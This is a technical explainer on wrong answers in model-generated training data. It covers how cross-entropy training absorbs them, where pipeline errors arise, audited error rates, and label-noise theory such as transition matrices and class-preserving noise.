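# Wrong answers in model-generated training data and what they do to maximum-likelihood training

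## Maximum-likelihood training on data written by a model

Large language models write text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. Developers train them on examples, and other language models now write a large share of those examples. Some of the answers in these model-written examples are wrong. Alpaca, a 2023 dataset of instructions with answers from a language model, contains the request "Calculate the average of the following three numbers: 10, 12, 15" with the answer 12.67. The correct average is 12.33. *Donkii* (2023), a study of errors in instruction datasets, lists this item under "bad math".

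Maximum likelihood, the standard training method, changes the model so that 12.67 becomes a more probable reply to that question, just as it would have done with 12.33. It does not add up the three numbers to check the answer.

### Labels, probabilities and the loss

In machine learning, the question is the input, and the answer paired with it in the training data is the label. The term comes from tasks where the answer was a category name, such as "spam", but it also covers a full written answer. An answer in the training data is a label whether or not it is correct, and researchers call wrong labels label noise.

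Suppose for the moment that only three replies to the question exist: 12.33, 12.67 and 12. For each of them the model computes a score z, which can be any number. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Scores of 3, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. This model would usually answer correctly.

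Maximum likelihood means choosing the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to give the training labels the highest possible joint probability. This probability is a product with one factor per example. A product of many thousands of small numbers is awkward to handle, so practitioners take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum and doesn't change which parameters are best. They then flip the sign to get a loss to minimise, called cross-entropy, which adds up the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each example's label. Minimising cross-entropy is therefore the same as maximising likelihood.

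The loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to its label, so unlikely labels produce large losses. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.105 at a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 at a probability of 0.01, about 44 times as much. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a model that assigns zero probability to even one training label has an infinite total loss, however well it predicts the others.

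Training lowers the loss in small steps, and the slope of the loss determines how hard each step pushes each answer's score. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the slope for cross-entropy: the label's score gets an upward push of 1 − p, where p is the label's current probability, and every other answer's score gets a downward push equal to its own probability. A label at 0.9 therefore gets a push of 0.1, and a label at 0.01 gets 0.99. In the three-answer example the label is 12.67, so its score rises by 0.886 while the correct answer's score falls by 0.844. A single full step of that size would raise the wrong answer's probability from 0.114 to 0.407 and lower the correct answer's from 0.844 to 0.534. Real steps are far smaller, and they change shared parameters rather than the scores themselves, so thousands of other examples, including correctly worked averages,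 also affect these scores. The probabilities the model settles on depend on how the wrong labels are distributed.

A high loss means only that the model gave the label a low probability. The label may be wrong, or the model may have something to learn from it. Li and colleagues measured the average probability that models gave to their training answers before any fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, averaged 0.81 on mathematical solutions. The average was around 0.50 on medical reasoning and around 0.01 on puzzles built from letters drawn in keyboard characters. A program generated those puzzles, so there is no reason to think their answers were wrong. They were new to the model, and cross-entropy assigns the same loss to a correct answer as to a wrong one with the same probability. Methods that use loss to find bad labels, or to reduce their weight in training,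 can therefore mistake correct but unfamiliar answers for errors.

### Answers made of many tokens

A written answer is a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model does not score whole answers against each other. It runs softmax over its entire vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of tokens, to get a probability for the next token, then does the same for the one after. The probability of an answer y = (y₁, …, y_T) to an input x is the product of these token probabilities, each of which depends on the input and on the tokens before it. Taking minus the logarithm gives a sum:

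L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters. Averaged over a dataset of inputs and desired outputs, this is the loss of supervised fine-tuning.

The full answer in Alpaca reads "The average of 10, 12, and 15 is 12.67." Suppose it splits into 17 tokens, and the model gives 16 of them a probability of 0.95 each and the wrong digits, "67", a probability of 0.02. (These figures are invented, but the pattern is typical.) The 16 easy tokens together contribute 0.82 to the loss, and the wrong token contributes 3.91. The wrong token therefore accounts for more than four-fifths of the loss, and it also pushes the model hardest. The other 16 tokens would also appear in a correct answer, so they still train the model to restate the question, write a full sentence, and stop at the end.

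In a longer answer, each term in the sum conditions on the label's earlier tokens, even where the model would have written something else. If a reasoning trace (a step-by-step solution that ends in a final answer) contains a mistake in its second line, the model learns to follow that mistake with the third line. Li and colleagues note that these traces can run to thousands of tokens and may be noisy, and they doubt that a capable model gains from having to reproduce every token.

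Supervised fine-tuning starts from a model that has already been through pretraining, the long first phase of training, which applies the same loss to huge amounts of general text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later phases, Nathan Lambert (2025) places supervised fine-tuning first among three methods. The other two are training on human preferences and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model the format of an answer and the basics of following instructions.

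Pretraining and fine-tuning have become harder to tell apart. PleIAs built a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens of model-written text from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, and *It's All Training* (2026) describes models of up to 13 billion parameters that were trained on it in one stage, with no separate fine-tuning. According to the same paper, other laboratories mix reasoning traces and other model outputs into their pretraining data, and unverified errors can come in with them. Both phases use the same loss, so a wrong answer affects the model in the same kind of way in either.

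### How a generated dataset is made

The model that writes the data is the teacher, and the model that learns from it is the student. The teacher is usually bigger. In *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, Lambert and Luccioni (2026) used a teacher with 32 billion parameters and students with 1, 7 and 13 billion. They kept the questions from existing collections of instructions, mathematics problems and programming tasks, and replaced the answers with the teacher's. The students then trained on the loss above, with the teacher's text as y.

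Maximum-likelihood training on a teacher's text treats that text as a hard label, meaning the one correct answer. An older method, which Lambert and Luccioni also tested, stores the teacher's probabilities for the 100 most likely tokens at every position and trains the student to match them. If the teacher split its probability between "33" and "67", a student trained this way would learn that split. A plain-text dataset keeps only the token the teacher wrote.

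Teacher and student can also be the same model. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had OpenAI's GPT-3 write its own training data, starting from 175 tasks written by hand. In each round, GPT-3 saw eight instructions, six written by people and two of its own from earlier rounds, and wrote new ones. It then judged whether each new instruction was a classification task. If it was, GPT-3 named a category and then wrote an input to fit it, because writing inputs first tended to produce too many from one category. For other tasks, it wrote the input first and then the output. Simple rules removed near-copies of existing instructions, tasks that mentioned images, and pairs whose output repeated the input, but no rule checked whether an answer was right.

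The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 for two passes over the resulting 52,445 instructions, which had 82,439 pairs of inputs and outputs. They computed the loss only on the output tokens, so GPT-3 learned to answer the questions rather than write them. This common choice makes a wrong answer matter more directly than a clumsy question.

Newer pipelines keep this outline and add stages. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than a thousand experiments to find out which stages help. They collect questions in mathematics, programming and science, keep the harder ones or those that draw long responses, have a teacher model write sixteen answers to each, and optionally check the answers. Their final dataset has 1.2 million examples. They found that students learned more from QwQ-32B than from DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on the benchmarks overall. A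 teacher's test score is evidently a poor guide to the value of its data, which is a reason to be careful about equating good training data with few errors.

When builders do check answers, they often use another model. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) describes a small pipeline of this kind for a model that routes support tickets and makes similar choices between named options. A language model writes short messages for which a given option should be the right one. In a second pass, a model sees the message and the options but not the intended answer, and the example is kept only if the model picks that answer. This removes many careless mismatches, but Khan and Misri note that "every label is a model opinion", and the check can't remove a mistake that both passes make.

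### Why builders accept some errors

Part of the reason is that nobody has the right answers. *ResearchMath-14K* (Son, Yi and colleagues, 2026) collected research-level mathematics problems, most of them open, and trained student models on 220,000 attempts at them. Two judge models rated about 4% of a sample of the attempts as correct, but the students still improved on advanced benchmarks.

Teacher-written data takes a lot of energy to generate, and a strict filter wastes some of that energy by discarding answers. Lambert and Luccioni found that fine-tuning the smallest student took 7.0 kilowatt-hours with the original answers and 16.65 with the teacher's, with most of the difference coming from generating the teacher's answers. Guha and colleagues tried several filters, including verification by a language model, and left out the checking stage because none clearly beat training on everything.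 However, their unfiltered set was twice as large as the filtered ones, so the comparison measures the trade-off between quantity and quality more than the harm from wrong answers.

Builders also argue that flawed examples are still useful for training. When one of the researchers behind *Self-Instruct* checked 200 of its examples, only 58% of the outputs were correct and acceptable, but Wang and colleagues judged most of the faulty examples useful because they had the right format or were partly right. The training results partly support this. On tasks it had not seen, fine-tuning raised GPT-3's score from 6.8 to 39.9 on a measure of word overlap with reference answers, just short of the 40.8 scored by an OpenAI model trained on human-written data. But before fine-tuning, GPT-3 mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point, and a wrong answer can correct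 those faults about as well as a right one. A student model that already follows instructions gains less from the correct tokens in a flawed answer, while the wrong ones can do it just as much harm.

*Donkii* reports two observations with very different outcomes. In the first, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a three-billion-parameter model on 6,985 examples. About 8% of the examples for one copy contained errors, and the other copy was trained with corrected versions of those examples. The copies scored 35.7 and 35.9, again on word overlap. The model trained on the faulty data even gave correct answers to questions it had been trained to answer wrongly. This was a preliminary test with a coarse measure, so it does not prove that an 8% error rate is safe.

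The other observation concerns T0, an older public model. One template in its training data asked whether two questions mean the same thing, but a processing mistake made every label an empty string. T0 now always returns an empty string when given that template. The errors were all identical, and the template had no correct labels to counteract them.

Both results came from maximum-likelihood training. The first question is therefore which wrong labels the model learns to reproduce, which average out, and how much accuracy is lost. The practical question is what builders can do about the wrong labels, whether by cleaning the data, changing the loss, or telling the model that an answer is wrong.

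## Where wrong answers come from and what patterns they follow

The scattered errors in *Donkii* did little harm, while T0's identical empty labels did a lot. This suggests that the number of wrong labels doesn't predict the damage by itself. Where the errors come from and how much they resemble each other also matter. Researchers use several different rules to decide which answers to count as wrong.

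### What counts as a wrong label

Let A(x) be the set of all valid answers to a question x. A label is wrong for x if it isn't in A(x). *What Is a Clarification?* (2026), a paper on ambiguous questions, uses a set of this kind and distinguishes it from the valid answers that a particular model can give. Only the full set matters for judging labels, because an answer's validity doesn't depend on whether every current model would give it or none would. If a question contradicts itself or omits a necessary fact, no ordinary answer is valid, and a right label has to point out the problem.

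A worked solution is judged right or wrong by its final answer. Advice and other free text have no final answer, so a label of that kind is wrong if it makes a false claim or doesn't follow the instruction.

A label that fits one reading of an ambiguous question is not wrong, but it can still mislead a model trained on it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes a Russian question about crows and eggs that can mean how many eggs a crow lays, how long it sits on them, or when it breeds. The training answer was 4–6 eggs. After training on such data, the model gave the same number in reply to a longer version of the question that was meant to ask about incubation time. It did have the right information, because it replied that incubation lasts 18–19 days when two short questions and answers came before the query.

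Automatic checks can mark a right answer wrong because of its format. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a study of how to check models that grade reasoning, marks answers to competition problems with a rule that tidies up the notation and compares plain numbers. The rule doesn't recognise every equivalent form, so some right answers may count as errors. Language models that act as graders have a similar weakness. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) checked 100 verdicts by each of three models on school-level word problems. The false positive rate (wrong answers accepted) was 15% for Gemma-2-27b and 4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o had no false positives but had a false negative rate (right answers rejected) of 10%. All of these mistakes involved units. Whether to accept "5" when the full answer is "5 hours" is a matter of convention, so an error count means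 little until the auditors have chosen one.

A solution can also reach the right answer by bad reasoning, for instance when two errors cancel out. Comparing final answers can't reveal this, so somebody has to read the steps. For *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), four annotators with mathematical training read 680 model-written solutions to 170 problems to find such cases. These solutions are not wrong labels by the definition above, but they contain false steps.

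Training data can also have faults of style and variety, which an audit that looks only for wrong answers would miss. In the training data for *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, answers about the age of a dead person were correct but regularly included unrequested dates of birth and death. When the prompt contained a single example with a birth year, the model also answered questions about the ages of dead writers with birth years, giving 1814 for Lermontov instead of 26. Rewording the training pairs in more varied styles removed both this problem and the one with the crows, at least on the examples tested. *Unveiling the Flaws* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) likewise attributes a loss of instruction-following ability to the uniform format of model-written questions and answers.

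### Where errors enter the pipeline

Some errors start with the question, because a model has invented one that has no answer. *MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well models detect errors in mathematics data, gives the example of a question that asks for the area of a rectangle 10 metres long and 5 metres wide with a perimeter of 50 metres. No such rectangle exists, because sides of those lengths give a perimeter of 30 metres. A teacher that multiplies the sides anyway produces a label of 50 square metres, which looks normal. GPT-3 made a similar mistake in *Self-Instruct*. It wrote a task about finding which of six job candidates had the highest salary, supplied a list of unexplained numbers for each candidate, and gave "Highest salary" as the answer.

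Liang and colleagues sort faulty questions into four types: badly expressed, missing a condition, self-contradictory, and unrealistic, such as one about a train carriage that holds 32.5 passengers. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) uses a similar list for unanswerable problems and adds questions about an object the text never mentions and texts with the question missing. Not every faulty question leads to a wrong label. Liang and colleagues also count a problem as badly expressed if it contains a lot of irrelevant detail, but a teacher can still work out how far a car went when the problem also gives the car's colour and its driver's age.

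The teacher may get the answer wrong even when the question is sound. Liang and colleagues separate logic errors from computing errors by the earliest mistake in the solution. Setting up the wrong equation is a logic error, while setting up the right one and then adding 5, 5 and 2 to get 10 is a computing error. Among 610 faulty answers, they counted 317 logic errors and 232 computing errors. The other 61 had sound methods and calculations but were incomplete or badly written, so some may not be strictly wrong.

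Factual errors are harder to spot because there is no calculation to repeat. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) reports model-written training answers with the wrong accreditation body or an invented score cutoff. Finding these errors means looking up each claim in an outside source.

Some pipelines try to avoid wrong answers by starting from the answer, but they can then pair it with the wrong question. *RV-Syn* (2025) has a model combine small functions into a program, a computer run the program to calculate the answer reliably, and another model write a question to match. One problem in the paper asks for the largest multiple of 9 below 10,000 that has only even digits, which is 8,820. If a program computed this answer and the question writer left out the condition about even digits, the right answer would be 9,999, and 8,820 would be a wrong label even though the program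 had no bug.

To catch such mismatches, the pipeline has a model solve each question from its text alone. It dropped 37% of the questions because no attempt matched the program's answer. These include both faulty questions and sound ones that the solver couldn't do, so the 37% isn't an error rate. *ReverseMath* (2026) uses a similar reversal. It hides a number in a problem and has a model write a new problem whose answer is that number. Its checks reject new problems that have more than one possible answer. They also reject those that give away the hidden number, because the leak leaves nothing to solve, even though it doesn't make the label wrong.

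Wrong answers can also enter training data through reference answers, the supposedly correct answers that come with a collection of questions. If a reference is wrong, a builder who keeps only the teacher's answers that match it discards the right answers and keeps those with the same error. *RREDCoT* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, uses problems from open-rs, a mathematics dataset compiled from several others. Based on manual inspection, the paper gives the dataset's error rate as 15, apparently meaning 15 per cent. Some questions looked trivial but were tagged "Hard" and had no worked solution. Almost all of those had wrong reference answers, which may explain why they were so difficult for models to learn.

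Such errors also spread when datasets copy problems from each other. In *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 1.45 million training problems whose answers a program can check, and traced more than 99.7% of them to 20 original sources. They did not measure error rates, but with so much copying, a wrong reference answer in one early collection can turn up in many later ones. When two copies of a clear question have different answers, at least one must be wrong, and Huang and colleagues lower a dataset's quality score for such conflicts. Comparing copies can't reveal a wrong answer they all share, because there is no conflict to find.

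### How many labels auditors have found wrong

Two more audits cover data outside school mathematics. *X-Coder* (2026) describes a pipeline that generates programming tasks with solutions and tests, and *SynthAVE* (2026) describes one that labels product attributes in online shops. *KisMATH* (2025) checked part of GSM8K, a widely used set of school math problems whose reference answers are older than most of the model-written data discussed here.

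| Audit | Sample | Judge | Share judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 200 examples written by GPT-3 in 2022 | one of the researchers | 42% of outputs |
| Liang and colleagues | 2,000 mathematics answers from three models | two trained annotators per answer, then experts | 20% on simple problems, 37% on challenging ones |
| *RV-Syn* | 1,000 examples from each of six mathematics datasets | GPT-4o | 1.4% to 10.6% of solutions |
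| *X-Coder* | 150 programming tasks | human auditors | 12.7% of solutions |
| *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* | 40 advice answers | one language model | 27.5%, or 40% on a looser count |
| *SynthAVE* | 400 product labels on which models had agreed | one expert | 3.0% |
| *KisMATH* | 1,000 GSM8K test problems | comparison with OpenAI's o3 | 1.1% of reference answers |

These percentages measure different things, and several are weak evidence about data in use today. GPT-3 is an old model that had no training in following instructions. In its output, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 79% of the inputs suited the instruction, and only 54% of the examples were entirely valid. The 42% figure comes from a sample of 200, so its margin of error is about seven percentage points either way. A single judge rated the sample, so we can't tell how far another would have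 agreed.

*MathDebugger* has the best evidence on how reliable its judges were. Thirty graduate students and ten reviewers annotated the answers, and the project excluded anyone whose accuracy fell below 90%. Their agreement on whether an answer was correct, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.87 for the simple problems and 0.76 for the challenging ones. The error rates depend partly on the study's design. Liang and colleagues deliberately chose answer-writing models of different strengths, the weakest with 1.5 billion parameters, and kept only answers to sound questions. Someone building a dataset with one strong teacher model should expect fewer errors in the answers, but also some faulty questions.

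The *RV-Syn* figures depend on how well GPT-4o judges solutions. *RV-Syn* tested this by having GPT-4o mark a smaller model's answers to benchmark questions with known answers. The results imply that GPT-4o accepted about 8% of the wrong answers and rejected about 5.5% of the right ones, probably in part because it also objected to faulty steps. A judge with those rates would report 5.5% errors in a dataset that had none, and five of the six datasets in the table scored between 4.9% and 10.6%. If the same rates held there, the true figure would be about 6% for the worst dataset, Mammoth2, and about zero for Numina-Math. The rates can't be exactly the same for every dataset, because *RV-Syn*'s own scored only 1.4%. Still, differences of two or three points between these datasets don't mean much.

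Estimating how many generated questions are faulty is even harder. GPT-4o found faults in 0.6% to 5.6% of the questions in the same six datasets, but the researchers had tested it only on answers. When Liang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a set of questions, half of them faulty, it classified about 72% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step* (Shen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives only an upper limit of 30% for the faulty share of raw questions from general-purpose models like GPT-4o. In the paper's published test set, 848 of 2,147 questions are faulty, but that share doesn't narrow the estimate because Shen and colleagues used a model to pick out likely faults before the experts started. Contradictions were the most common fault in that set, with 300 cases.

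Different model judges can also give very different error counts. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports an audit of HH-RLHF, a dataset in which each label records which of two replies is better. Among pairs that a statistical screen had flagged, Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors, at least two of three model judges confirmed 118, and all three confirmed 38. Preferences leave more room for disagreement than arithmetic does, but these counts are a poor basis for an exact error rate, because requiring all three judges to agree cuts the count to a fifth.

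Models also struggle to judge solutions to hard math problems. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* that a model often approved wrong solutions when it had no reference to compare them with. Even with a reference, the share of its critiques that passed a validation step fell from 91.8% on GSM8K to 27.1% on olympiad problems.

Human audits avoid some of this, but they are slow and expensive. The audit in *MathDebugger* took two months and cost about $50,000. In *QUEST* (2026), a project on training research agents, an annotator could need more than an hour to inspect a single task, so ten annotators covered 100 of the tasks with objective answers. Most audits are therefore small and can easily miss rare kinds of error.

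### Random, class-dependent and input-dependent noise

The noise rate, written η, is the share of training examples whose label is wrong. Two datasets with the same noise rate can contain very different errors. Researchers describe the pattern of errors with a transition matrix, a table whose entry Tᵢⱼ is the chance that an example with the right answer i is labeled j. Each row adds up to 1, and the diagonal entries are the chances of a correct label.

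In *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026), an automatic extractor labelled each note with the client's main need, and one of the researchers then labelled 250 notes by hand. The two agreed on 69% of them. The researcher confirmed 94% of the 16 transport labels and 85% of the 65 housing labels, but only 2 of the 10 "other" labels.

Suppose a dataset has just these three categories, equally common, and 30% of the labels are wrong. Random noise, also called symmetric noise, spreads the errors evenly over the wrong categories:

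| Right answer | Labelled housing | Labelled transport | Labelled other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Transport | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Other | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

With K categories, the noise rate η alone determines every entry in the table. Each diagonal entry is 1 − η, and every other entry is η/(K − 1).

Under class-dependent noise, the chances vary with the right answer but with nothing else about the note. The following figures are invented, and they also give a noise rate of 30%:

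| Right answer | Labelled housing | Labelled transport | Labelled other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Transport | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Other | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Housing and transport notes are now mostly labeled correctly, but a note about some other need is more than twice as likely to be labeled "housing" as to get its correct label. The overall noise rate doesn't show this. The percentages from the case-note audit can't go straight into the matrix, because they give the chance that a given label is right, while each row of the matrix starts from the right answer and gives the chance of each label.

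With input-dependent noise, the chance of each answer can differ from note to note, even when the right answer is the same, so each input x has its own matrix, T(x). A long note about an eviction that turns out to result from a missing bus connection is harder to label as transport than a short note about a broken-down car. The case-note audit also found low agreement on notes that mentioned several needs, where the extractor and the human reader often picked different ones.

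A full matrix for written answers would need a row and a column for every possible text, so nobody writes one down. Two of its features still matter: how much the chance of an error varies between questions, and whether the wrong answers to a question vary widely or are mostly the same.

### Why model errors are seldom random

The audits contradict random noise, under which hard and easy questions would be equally likely to have wrong labels. *MathDebugger*'s annotators found errors in 163 of 800 answers (20%) to problems based on GSM8K and in 447 of 1,200 (37%) based on MATH, the harder collection. In *Auditing the Judge*, the share of wrong answers ranged from 6.1% to 49.4% across six groups of test results on the same two collections.

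A wrong label can also make an easy question look hard, as with the trivial "Hard" problems in open-rs. The clearest evidence is in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026). In its tasks, a model tries to fix a software issue, and a set of tests serves as the reference answer. Among tasks that a model never solved, 74% had tests that could reject a correct fix, compared with 20% among those it sometimes solved. Human labels from another project gave a similar split, 61% against 21%.

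About half of the faults involved tests for behaviour that the issue didn't require. When the researchers added the missing requirement to some of the task descriptions, the model's number of successes in eight attempts rose by an average of 2.1 on those tasks and didn't rise on unchanged ones. Some of the apparent difficulty had therefore come from bad labels. This means a builder can't tell from a model's repeated failures on a question whether the model or the label is at fault.

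Model errors also repeat when the same model answers a question several times. If a teacher gives 60% of the probability to one particular wrong answer, about ten of sixteen sampled answers will contain it. If errors were instead random noise on an open question with 1,000 equally likely wrong answers, two wrong answers would match only once in 1,000 pairs. The amount of repetition also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. A low temperature concentrates sampling on the model's likeliest answer, so nearly all of the answers may be the same.

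*Aryabhata 2* (2026) shows how strongly failures can concentrate on particular questions. The researchers suspected that some answer keys in a science and mathematics dataset were wrong, so they had one model solve each question and another compare the result with the key. The first attempt matched the key on about 80% of the questions. For each of the rest, they sampled four more solutions and accepted the key if any of them matched. If every question had had the same 80% chance of a match on every attempt, this second round would have confirmed 99.8% of the remaining keys, but it confirmed only about 40%. Either some of those keys are wrong or the solver keeps failing on the same questions, and quite possibly both are true.

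Errors can also repeat across different questions. In the *X-Coder* audit, 94% of the wrong test labels came from tasks that specified a function but no standard format for input and output, which produced tests whose expected output was empty. Choosing each test output by vote did not help because the fault affected the whole task. The failure closely resembles T0's empty strings. A simple program can recognise it, so the researchers added a filter to remove it before building the final dataset.

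There is less direct evidence that different models share their errors, but there are good reasons to expect it. Many models learn from the same web pages and copied problem collections, and a student model learns its teacher's mistakes. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* reports that a smaller classifier inherited a weakness from the two Qwen models that labelled its training texts. A manual check found that both the labelling models and the classifier did worse on the rarer categories.

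*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) looked for multiple-choice questions on which many models chose the same option marked wrong, then reviewed the suspicious ones by hand. Such agreement can mean that the models share a misconception, or that they are right and the answer key is wrong. In *SynthAVE*, the expert overturned 12 of 400 product labels even though the labelling pipeline and a majority of judge models had agreed on them. That is a small share, but more votes from similar models would not correct these errors.

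Models don't share all their errors. The three judges of HH-RLHF reached the same verdict on just 48% of pairs. A mix of models can catch some errors that several copies of one model would repeat, but that doesn't make their votes independent.

### Why the data alone cannot reveal the errors

Suppose a teacher answers the same question 100 times, giving A 70 times and B 30 times. A may be right, in which case the teacher errs 30% of the time. The question may be hard and B right, in which case the teacher errs 70% of the time. Or the question may be ambiguous and every answer valid. All three explanations fit the 100 labels equally well. Another 10,000 answers would measure the 70–30 split more precisely but would not show which explanation is correct.

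The general case follows the same logic. Write y for the right answer and ỹ for the label in the dataset. The chance of seeing label j on input x is

P(ỹ = j | x) = Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ(x) · P(y = i | x)

We can estimate only the left-hand side from the data. The right-hand side has two unknowns, the noise matrix T(x) and the probabilities of the right answers. Setting T(x) to the identity matrix, which treats every label as correct, always fits the data. Under input-dependent noise, T(x) can also change freely from one question to the next, so many other solutions fit equally well. The noise is therefore not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind could not determine it.

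*Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* distinguishes the true distribution of labels from the one that the labelling model produces. Collecting more labels from the model gives a better estimate of the model's distribution but does not change the gap between that distribution and the true one.

Random and class-dependent noise are easier to estimate than input-dependent noise because the same matrix applies to every input. With three categories, the matrix has only six free numbers, two per row, and there are thousands of examples to estimate them from. If a builder knows for certain that some notes are about housing, the labels on those notes give an estimate of the housing row, which also applies to the difficult housing notes. This doesn't work under input-dependent noise, because the builder can't tell from the labels on easy notes how often the hard ones are wrong.

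A common way to fill the gap is to assume that the right answer to each question is also the most frequent one, which would make A correct in the example above. This works if the teacher's errors are spread across different answers, but fails on questions where the teacher keeps making the same mistake. The alternative is to use information from outside the dataset, such as a calculation, a trusted source or a person who solves the problem. Researchers found the wrong answers in open-rs this way, after they noticed that some of the "Hard" questions looked easy and checked them by hand.

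## What maximum likelihood learns from wrong labels

Suppose a teacher answers a question with A 70% of the time and with B the other 30%, as in the last example. A student trained on enough of these labels will give A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, whether A is right, B is right or both are.

The pushes that cross-entropy puts on the scores explain why. Write q for the share of labels that are A, and p for the student's current probability of A. A label of A pushes A's score up by 1 − p, and a label of B pushes it down by p. The average push is therefore

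q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p

A's score rises while p is below q, falls while p is above q, and stops moving when the two are equal.

### The distribution that minimises the loss

The loss itself leads to the same result for any number of answers. With unlimited data, the average loss on a question is −Σⱼ qⱼ log pⱼ, where qⱼ is answer j's share of the labels and pⱼ is the student's probability for it. This splits into two parts:

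−Σⱼ qⱼ log pⱼ = −Σⱼ qⱼ log qⱼ + Σⱼ qⱼ log(qⱼ / pⱼ)

The first part depends only on the labels, so training can't change it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the label shares. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, proves that this divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The loss is therefore lowest when pⱼ = qⱼ for every answer. On the 70–30 question, the loss can't fall below 0.61.

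As in the previous section, the label shares are qⱼ = Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ(x) · cᵢ, where T(x) is the transition matrix and cᵢ is the probability that answer i is right. Maximum likelihood trains the student to match the noisy distribution q, and nothing in the loss moves the student towards c.

The argument holds if there are unlimited labels and the student can set its probabilities for each question separately. It also applies to written answers, because a student that learns how often each token came next in the labels reproduces the distribution of whole answers.

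### When the right answer stays on top

A student that has learned the noisy distribution can still get every question right by always giving its most likely answer, provided that the right answer is also the most common label. In *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, Toner and Storkey (2024) call noise "class-preserving" if it leaves the most likely answer unchanged. In their example, some wolves in a set of animal photos are labeled "dog", and the noise is class-preserving as long as a wolf is more likely to be labeled "wolf" than "dog".

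Suppose each question has exactly one right answer among K possible ones. The right answer's share of the labels is 1 − η. Under random noise each wrong answer gets η/(K − 1), so the right answer leads if

1 − η > η/(K − 1), which rearranges to η < (K − 1)/K

If the wrong labels on a question are spread evenly over the wrong answers, the right answer is still the most common label as long as the noise rate η is below 75% with four possible answers, or below 90% with ten. If the wrong labels all give the same wrong answer, that answer's share of the labels is η, so the right answer is the most common only if η is below 50%, no matter how many possible answers there are.

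Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, prove a general version. When every question has one certain answer, the most likely label is always right if and only if the diagonal entry is the largest in every row of every question's transition matrix. They also trained a small network on images of handwritten digits, replacing more and more of the labels at random. Its accuracy stayed close to the best possible until about 90% of the labels were wrong, then dropped sharply, as the formula predicts for ten digits.

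These limits apply to each question separately, so comparing them with a dataset's overall noise rate can mislead. Suppose the teacher gets each question in one half of the dataset wrong 10% of the time and each question in the other half wrong 70% of the time, and its wrong answers to any given question are all the same. A student that gives its most likely answer will get half of the questions wrong, even though the overall noise rate of 40% looks safe.

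Real noise can also be much milder than its rate suggests. Zhu and colleagues examined CIFAR-10N, a set of small photos labeled by people. In its noisiest version, 40% of the labels are wrong, yet they estimate that the most likely label is wrong for at most about 4% of the photos. The estimate is rough because it comes from comparing two trained classifiers. A model-written dataset with the same noise rate could do far more damage, because a teacher model that gets a question wrong often repeats the same wrong answer.

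### Close decisions

Some inputs don't determine the right answer. Suppose many case notes say only that a client can't get to work, and that 55% of these clients need transport while 45% need housing nearer their job. A perfect labeller would produce labels in those proportions. If a labeller instead marks 20% of the transport cases as housing and makes no other mistakes, only 11% of the labels on these notes are wrong. But the share of transport labels falls to 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44 and the share of housing labels rises to 0.56, so the student's most likely answer changes from transport to housing.

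Random noise can't cause this reversal while it stays below its limit. It turns an answer's clean probability c into

q = (1 − Kη/(K − 1)) · c + η/(K − 1)

The same formula applies to every answer, so the answers keep their order as long as the expression in brackets is positive, which again means η < (K − 1)/K. Zhu and colleagues prove that random noise is the only kind with this guarantee. The noise rate may differ from question to question, but if the errors on an uncertain question favour one wrong answer even slightly, some clean distribution is close enough to a tie for those errors to change the decision.

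### What sampling does to the errors

Users often sample from a model's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely answer, and this brings back some of the teacher's errors. On a question with four possible answers and a noise rate of 40%, the student learns a probability of 0.6 for the right answer. The remaining 0.4 is split evenly among the three wrong answers (0.133 each) if the noise is random, but it all goes to one wrong answer if the teacher always makes the same mistake.

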